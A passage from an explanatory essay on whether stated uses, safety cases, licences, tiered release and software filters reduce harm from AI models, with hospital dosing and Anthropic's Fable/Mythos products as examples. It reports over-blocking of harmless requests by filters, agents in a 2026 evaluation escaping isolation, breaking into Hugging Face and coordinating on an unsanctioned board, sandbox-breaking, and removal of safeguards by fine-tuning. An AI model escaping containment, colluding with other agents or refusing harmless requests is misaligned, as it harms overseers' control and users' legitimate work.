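1. The model made no dangerous mistakes in 6,000 representative questions, so with 95 percent confidence it makes one in no more than 1 in 2,000 answers.
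2. The pharmacist catches nine out of ten dangerous mistakes, so no more than 1 in 20,000 answers leads to a dangerous dose.
3. The staff ask 10,000 questions a year, so the hospital should expect no more than about one dangerous dose every two years.
4. This is acceptable, because the hospital's present method does worse.

Each step in the safety case can be wrong, but a critic can check them individually, which would be much harder with a bare statement that the model "passed." For example, the pharmacist's success rate may come from a trial in which everyone was paying attention, and it could fall after months of correct answers. The hospital may also have underestimated how many mistakes its current method catches.

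By this argument, little of the result comes from the model. Another hospital with the same model and test results but no pharmacist could expect up to five dangerous doses a year.

A group at the University of York that includes Ibrahim Habli proposed a general pattern for such arguments in 2025, called the BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded). It is balanced because it covers safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. It is integrated because it combines technical evidence with evidence about the people and organisations involved. It is grounded in established safety practice, which includes taking context into account and keeping effort proportionate to the risk.

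The York group intends the BIG argument for systems built on general-purpose models as well as for narrow ones. To use it, the hospital would ask who could be harmed, whether the benefits and risks fall on the same people, and what new kinds of dangerous behaviour the model might introduce, and would then support each answer with evidence. A developer's tests of the model would provide some of that evidence. This is more realistic than seeking a single pass for the model, because the argument can cover what the developer could not know.

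It still requires a stated use. The 40 drugs, the adult patients, the pharmacist and the 10,000 questions come from the hospital's plans, and without those plans the argument could not get past its first step. Even that step depends on knowing which questions are representative. An inability argument can do without a stated use, but for harms a model can cause, such as giving a wrong dose, somebody has to say where and how people will use the model.

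A company that runs a public chatbot can partly make up for the lack of a stated use by measuring how people use it. It can estimate from its records what share of conversations concern medicines, test the model on those conversations separately, and repeat the calculation every month. A developer that publishes its model's weights has no such records. It may never learn that a clinic has downloaded the model, let alone how many of the clinic's questions are about doses.

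## Whether stated uses and restrictions reduce harm

Manheim also wants developers to tell people clearly not to use a model outside its stated uses. Such an instruction is very easy to write, and most large developers already publish long lists of forbidden uses, but it is much less clear whether these lists prevent harm. A rule against asking a chatbot about medicines does not protect people who never see it if the chatbot answers anyway.

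### How a restriction could work

If the company with the public chatbot added that rule to its terms, the effect on people like the man with the headache would probably be small. He would have to notice the rule at two in the morning, believe that it matters and have someone, such as a pharmacist, to ring instead. A hospital's purchasing team is more likely to read the terms, and could rule out the chatbot before any patient depends on it. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) recommends that developers of open models publish suggested uses, limitations and steps to reduce misuse. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, adds that it is difficult to make sure anyone follows this guidance.

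The rule can also be a term in the company's contracts with businesses. The company can then close the account of a start-up that sells a medicines app built on the model. The term prevents harm if the company finds out in time, or if the start-up avoids medicines because it expects to be caught.

Engineers can turn the rule into a filter that blocks questions about medicines, even from people who have never read the terms. OpenAI described this kind of enforcement for GPT-4, saying that it used software and human reviewers to find content that broke its rules, and that it warned, suspended or banned users who kept breaking them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes that description and notes that OpenAI wrote far less about enforcement when it released a later model, o3.

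Finally, the rule can shift blame. If a court cuts the man's compensation because he ignored the rule, he bears part of the cost instead of the company, and his kidney injury is no less severe. Shifting responsibility can still reduce harm when it falls on someone who can prevent it. For example, a start-up that knows it will pay for injuries to teenagers has a reason to test its app on the questions teenagers ask. But the man cannot test the chatbot, and a company that no longer expects to pay has less reason to fix it.

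Filters and account bans have the most direct effect on harm, but even a well-enforced rule can cause harm by withholding sound answers. Suppose people ask the chatbot 100,000 questions about medicines a year, and 2 percent of the answers are dangerous. If 30 percent of people notice a written warning not to ask them, and half of those obey it, the chatbot gives 300 fewer dangerous answers. A filter that blocks 90 percent of the questions prevents 1,800. In both cases, people also lose 49 sound answers for every dangerous one prevented, and they still have the ailments they wanted to ask about.

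What they do next decides whether the rule helped. Suppose that pharmacists give dangerous advice 0.1 percent of the time, and that people who guess make a dangerous mistake 15 percent of the time. If *x* is the share of people who guess after the chatbot turns them away, the rule reduces harm only when

0.1% × (1 − x) + 15% × x < 2%

which means that *x* must be below about 13 percent. The figures are invented, but the comparison applies to any restriction on a useful service. A rule against helping people make biological weapons is much easier to justify, because hardly anyone it turns away would do something more dangerous instead.

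### How many developers state their restrictions

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their flagship models. All 13 stated which uses they permit and which they forbid. Only four published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released their model, and only three disclosed how well their precautions worked. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but Wan and colleagues had changed most of the indicators.

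Five of the indicators concern acceptable use policies, the documents in which companies list forbidden uses. Anthropic was the only company to satisfy all five, which include disclosing how and how often a company enforces its policy. Meta satisfied only the two that every company did. It disclosed who could use its model and for what, but not how or how often it enforced those rules.

Meta's Llama 4 is the clearest example of a major release with missing safety documents. Wan and colleagues note that Meta published no technical report for it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta did not publish an assessment of Llama 4 against its own safety framework, which did not commit the company to publishing one. Google, DeepSeek and xAI were also among the nine companies that did not publish the results of pre-release risk tests when they released their models.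 All these models were released before California enacted SB 53, so later ones may come with more documents.

Small developers usually publish their models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, with a "model card" describing each one. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 open-weight models with the most downloads in January 2026. Almost all had a card, but only 106 of the 500 (21.2 percent) had an acceptable use policy. That count excludes Alibaba's Qwen models, another 19.2 percent of the sample, because neither their cards nor their licences mention Alibaba's policy for them. Including them would nearly double the share, but few people are likely to learn about a policy they have to find for themselves.

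Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones in this sample. Many of the cards also contained warnings such as "may generate harmful content", but no details of what the developer had tested or how the model had failed. A hospital cannot tell from such a warning whether the model gets drug doses wrong or only gives rude replies.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used software to turn the public information about a much larger sample, 97,940 Hugging Face models, into standard records. They also found that information about limitations and responsible use was sparse or missing. The software may have missed some of what developers wrote in ordinary prose, so the model cards may contain more.

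*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports a more favourable result, with roughly 60 percent of 100 sampled model cards covering uses outside the model's intended scope. A developer can cover such uses in one sentence, whereas a use policy is a set of rules. The paper also reports that cards often mention limitations and safety tests but rarely describe them in depth.

Large companies nearly always state forbidden uses, while most open-weight models come without a use policy. Developers in both groups say much more about what people should not do than about how well any measure prevents it.

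### What a licence can do after download

Most open-weight developers do not try to restrict use through their licences. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4 percent of 500 popular models had permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which let people use a model for almost any purpose. Another 17.8 percent had custom licences that include a use policy, such as the one for Meta's Llama models. Google's Gemma models, 3.4 percent of the sample, had a separate policy.

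A policy published separately from the licence often has little legal force. Suppose a developer releases a model under Apache 2.0 and posts a page on its website that forbids medical use. A clinic downloads the model and uses it to suggest doses. If the developer objects, the clinic can reply that it never agreed to the policy, and that the Apache licence grants broad rights without requiring users to accept further conditions. American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Chae and colleagues conclude that the licence will often override the policy.

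One proposal is to rewrite the Apache licence for AI models and make the use policy part of it. That would remove the conflict between the licence and the policy, but the new licence could still be hard to enforce. Open-source licences depend on copyright, which requires a human author, and courts have not settled whether it protects a model's weights. To enforce the licence against the clinic, the developer would also need to know that the clinic exists.

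Özcan and colleagues cite a case in which someone allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's licence forbade military use. A developer can complain or sue over such a breach, but it cannot switch off copies that people have already downloaded. People who have the weights can also remove built-in safeguards by training the model further. Users sometimes weaken those safeguards by accident when they adapt a model to a new task, and standard tests may not reveal the change.

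Partnership on AI warns that restrictive licences may push users towards models with fewer restrictions, and so reduce use of, and investment in, the safest models. Enforcing a licence also costs money, and normally only the rights holder or its representative can do it.

The restrictions in a downloaded model's licence work better against accidental harm than against deliberate harm, though people may do a lot of harm by accident. A hospital's lawyers will probably read the licence, and a ban on medical use may persuade the hospital to choose another model. A gang that writes scam emails is already breaking the law and has little reason to worry about breach of contract.

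Hosting sites have some power that developers lack. Partnership on AI suggests that they check the documents that come with a model and respond to reports of misuse. Chae and colleagues also propose that sites remove models that people repeatedly misuse and require users to acknowledge safety information before downloading. Removing a model makes it harder to find but does not affect copies people already have.

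### Releasing in tiers

Because nobody can recall published weights, Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, want the main check to happen before anyone downloads them. Their proposal has roughly these steps:

1. Government AI safety institutes work with specialists in fields such as biosecurity to set risk thresholds and document how to test for them.
2. Developers assess each model against those standards before release.
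3. Models below the thresholds remain open to everyone, which would probably include most current ones.
4. For a model that exceeds a threshold but has clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials can download the weights. UK Biobank handles access to its health data in a similar way.
5. Other researchers can work with the model in a closed environment, or "sandbox", without getting the weights.
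6. Some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

The proposal turns a restriction on use into a restriction on access, which is easier to enforce. A developer can check a biologist's credentials once but could never monitor everything the biologist does with the weights. A vetted researcher could still leak the weights, though, and a single leak would make the access restriction ineffective. Verification and sandboxes also cost money, which a small developer may not have.

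A tier works only if developers of similar models adopt it. Özcan and colleagues compare Anthropic's Opus 4, which Anthropic flagged in 2025 as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, with DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek published R1's weights with few restrictions, although R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks reported that July. The comparison shows that one company's caution achieves little if a competitor publishes an equivalent model, but it does not show that R1 was equally dangerous, because those benchmarks did not measure help with weapons.

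This approach gives Manheim part of what he wants, since somebody tests the model against a published standard that it can fail. But the tiers sort models mainly by the worst thing people could do with them, so a model in the most open tier could still be unfit for suggesting drug doses.

### Limits that nothing enforces

Koopman and Widen argue that a limit on use is inadequate unless something enforces it. They expect a driverless car to notice when it has left its operational design domain. As evidence, they cite accidents on American roads, where regulators investigated a pattern of collisions between cars with a driving automation system and emergency vehicles. The pattern involved at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. In these crashes, the system did not enforce the limits on where drivers could use it, and did too little to make them watch the road. The eventual recall did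 not concern a particular fault that engineers could reproduce.

Koopman and Widen also describe fatal crashes in which cars ran under lorries crossing the road. The manufacturer held that drivers should avoid such situations themselves, but the crashes kept happening. Koopman and Widen write that blaming someone other than the technology is easy in many of these cases but unlikely to prevent the next accident.

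Some limits are easy to enforce. For example, a system designed for motorways can be programmed not to switch on when the map shows a road with cross-traffic. Limits are much harder to enforce when the system has to detect that something is wrong. Robotaxis have dragged downed power lines and emergency tape along a street, and one drove through a construction zone into wet concrete. A rule against entering closed roads would not have stopped that car, because it could not detect that the road was closed.

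These incidents show how unenforced limits fail, but they don't show how often it happens. Koopman and Widen chose them to expose gaps in safety definitions, and do not compare crash rates between cars that enforce their limits and cars that do not. They also acknowledge that human drivers make all the same mistakes.

The argument applies directly to AI agents, which are models that take actions with tools such as a browser or a bank account. Suppose a firm tells an agent to spend no more than $200 on any order of office supplies. If the agent misreads a price in another currency, it can break the rule by mistake. A payment card with a $200 limit would block the order even if the agent misread the price.

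Enforcing a rule such as "do not give medical advice" requires software that can recognise medical advice, and none of the models tested in *OffTopicEval* could reliably refuse requests outside their intended use. Khlaaf's idea of an operational design domain for AI systems also needs a means of enforcement, since writing down the domain does not keep a system inside it. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

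Designers also have to decide what an agent should do when it reaches a limit. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine has obeyed its instructions but created a new danger. An agent that halts halfway through a payroll run may leave half the staff unpaid, so finishing the run and then asking for help might be safer.

### One model under two sets of rules

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model but have different restrictions. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply through verification programmes to use Mythos, which lacks some of Fable's restrictions.

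Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's safeguards block most biology research tasks and high-risk cybersecurity tasks, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw. An older model answers these requests instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Some business customers can also use Mythos inside a tool that scans code for flaws, without joining the cybersecurity programme.

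A ban on these tasks for everyone would hurt defenders as well as attackers. Help Net Security quotes an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, as saying that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's vulnerability discovery measures. In Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Separate access rules let Mozilla use that ability without offering it to would-be attackers.

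Restrictions enforced by software still block people who mean no harm. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it warned in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would sometimes block harmless requests, and said they would act in under 5 percent of sessions. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are just as robust. If so, many of Fable 5.1's blocks probably stopped people who posed no danger.

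Safeguards can also reduce a model's performance on ordinary tasks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal software blog, cites Anthropic's results showing that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on the Terminal-Bench test. The post attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards acting on unrelated tasks. It also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the older fallback model, so the safeguards kept those attackers away from the more capable model even though they didn't prevent every attack.

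Enforcement also requires monitoring users. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reported that Anthropic would keep data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to detect new kinds of attack. With earlier models, paying customers could opt out of data retention. One of Fable 5's restrictions made the model less useful, without notice, to anyone who seemed to be building a competing frontier model. A hidden restriction may work, but it cannot serve as the clear instruction that Manheim asks for.

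Manheim could also object that "safe for general use", Anthropic's description of Fable 5, is as vague as the imagined chatbot company's "everyday use". The verification programmes are closer to his conditions because they give specific organisations access for a specific kind of work.

Anthropic offers the same weights to the public under one set of safeguards and to vetted organisations under another. People who think that only uses can be safe or unsafe can point to this arrangement, since so much depends on the filters and the customer that it would be odd to call the shared model simply "safe" or "unsafe". Their opponents can reply that the filters are there because of a hazard in the model itself. Anthropic wrote that, without safeguards, people could misuse Fable 5's abilities to cause serious damage. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any filters that run outside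 it.

People who think safety comes in degrees can say that Fable is safer than Mythos against some kinds of misuse and less useful for some kinds of work. They still need to know who decides when it is safe enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this kind, and that it released a public version less than three months later. The safeguards may have improved that quickly, or the company may have become more willing to accept the risk. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing what level of protection Anthropic required at each point.

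### The dispute with the Pentagon

The American government has treated Anthropic's power over its model as a danger in itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company sought assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

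In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

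Neither finding, as reported, settles whether the two forbidden uses would cause harm. The appeals court's finding concerns what a supplier could do to a customer that depends on it, a worry that also applies outside the military. The control that lets a developer prevent misuse also lets it interrupt uses that its customer considers essential. For example, if a developer tightened a filter overnight, a hospital's dosing tool might stop answering mid-shift.

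A contract could reduce that conflict if the developer and the hospital agreed on the limits in advance and the developer promised not to change them without notice. This would prevent unwelcome surprises, but it would not satisfy a customer that rejects every restriction.

Meta forbade military use of its open-weight models but had no practical way to prevent it. Anthropic, by contrast, kept enough influence over Claude for a government to regard it as a threat. A military customer that wants no interference therefore has a reason to prefer downloaded weights, even if the licence forbids what it plans to do.

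### The missing study

A direct test of whether restrictions reduce harm would compare harm rates with and without them. Counts of policies and blocked requests do not measure how many people avoided an injury or a theft. Chae and colleagues list such a comparison as future work. They suggest tracking misuse rates over time for models with more and less complete documentation, and running experiments on developers who build with these models, but they warn that cause and effect would be hard to establish.

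A simple comparison between companies could easily mislead. A company that writes a careful policy probably also trains its model more carefully, so a reduction in harm that came from the training might be attributed to the policy. A company that looks harder for misuse will also find more of it, which could make its policy seem less effective than it is. Outsiders cannot easily correct for either problem. Wan and colleagues found that no company published detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model, and without those outsiders cannot turn a count of incidents into a rate.

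Anthropic's Fable 5.2 blocks far fewer requests than Fable 5.1, but Anthropic upgraded the model at the same time as it changed the filter. If misuse rose or fell, nobody could tell whether the filter or the new model was responsible.

A chatbot company could avoid these problems by assigning users at random. Half of those who ask about medicines would see the usual warning, and the other half would see a more prominent one. Comparing two warnings is easier to defend than withholding one. Researchers would ask both groups what they did next and whether they came to harm. Their answers would include people who gave up on the chatbot and guessed, whom the company's records would miss.

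The study would have to be large because serious harm is rare. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the harm rates in the two groups, the number of people in each group should be about

n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. To detect a fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, the company would need about 470,000 people in each group. A popular chatbot has enough users for that, though following them up would be expensive.

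Open-weight models are harder to study because their developers cannot see who uses them. A hosting site could show the use policy prominently to a random half of the people who download a model, then ask both halves what they built. Comparing the answers would measure whether the policy changes behaviour among people who answer surveys, but would almost certainly miss people who use the model to commit crimes.

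Biological attacks are far too rare for an experiment to measure whether a filter prevents them. Developers can instead hire experts to try to bypass the filter and see how much useful help they get, but the result depends on how closely those experts resemble the people the filter is meant to stop.
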